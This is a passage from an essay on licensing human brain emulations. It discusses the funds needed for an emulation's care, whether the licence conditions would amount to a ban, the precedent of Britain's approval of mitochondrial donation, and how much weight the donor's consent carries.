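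The fund for an emulation's care may need to be large, because an emulation does not age and could need support indefinitely. If it cost $10,000 a year to run and the fund earned 3% after inflation, the donor would have to leave about $333,000. At $1 million a year, she would have to leave about $33 million. These costs are invented, but unless running an emulation became cheap, few dying patients could qualify without help. Linssen and Koene worry that people who could not afford a good emulation might live in a state of mental impairment or develop disorders unknown in nature. They suggest a legal minimum for fidelity and clear liability for operators whose models cause damage. Any money left in the fund should never go to the operator, who would otherwise profit from switching the emulation off.

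### Whether the conditions amount to a ban

Within a few years, legislators could provide the guardian, the right to own hardware and the rule against selling scans. But nobody can yet reliably identify distress in an emulation, check before running a model that it matches the donor's brain closely enough, or prevent secret copies. For now, a licence that required all this would be a ban, and the dying patient could fairly complain that the government had disguised its refusal as a list of requirements.

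The complaint would be justified if no evidence could ever satisfy the requirements. Mitochondrial donation in Britain is a more hopeful precedent. The treatment, which uses part of a second woman's egg to avoid passing on an inherited disease, was prohibited until Parliament allowed it in 2015. Parliament did so after several expert reviews, because scientists could answer specific questions about safety. The fertility regulator approves each patient separately, and by July 2025 doctors had reported eight births.

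Conditions for emulation should be specific and possible to meet. Requiring a laboratory to prove that an emulation will not suffer would amount to a ban, since nobody could prove that about a baby either. A laboratory might, however, show that it could predict from an emulated monkey's activity when the living monkey would have chosen a painkiller. The rule on secret copies also has to allow for some risk. Linssen and Koene think that complete computer security may be unattainable because attackers improve along with defenders, so the licence should require a high standard of security but not perfection.

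Delay would still hurt some patients, particularly those whose preservation fails while they wait. But a ban on running emulations need not forbid preserving brains, so many patients would keep the chance of being emulated later.

### What consent would add

A more serious objection to the exception is that the donor's consent justifies little once a laboratory meets the other conditions. Suppose a laboratory meets every condition except consent, and emulates a man who left his body to science but never mentioned emulation. The emulation, who may be the same man or a new person with his memories, wakes gently and is glad to be there. It has a guardian and enough money, and it can choose to stop running. The laboratory has wronged the man by using his brain and memories without permission. But if the emulation is a new person, it is hard to see how it has been wronged any more than a willing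 donor's emulation would be.

If a laboratory had the donor's perfect consent but met none of the other conditions, almost every reason for the ban would still apply. The emulation could suffer unnoticed, its owner could copy it a thousand times, and no court would hear its case.

Suppose the other conditions reduce the chance of severe suffering from 10% to 0.1%. The donor's consent could then justify only the remaining 0.1% chance, even if everyone were certain that the emulation was the donor.

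If the case for licensing emulations rests mainly on safeguards, a machine designed from scratch might seem to deserve a licence too. A defender of the exception can reply that such a machine would probably fail the condition about distress, because its makers would have no similar human brain to compare it with, but that reason doesn't depend on anyone's consent either.

Consent would still matter in practice, because several safeguards, such as recordings made during life and agreed signals for distress, depend on the donor's cooperation. A careful laboratory would therefore look for a willing donor even if the law did not require consent.
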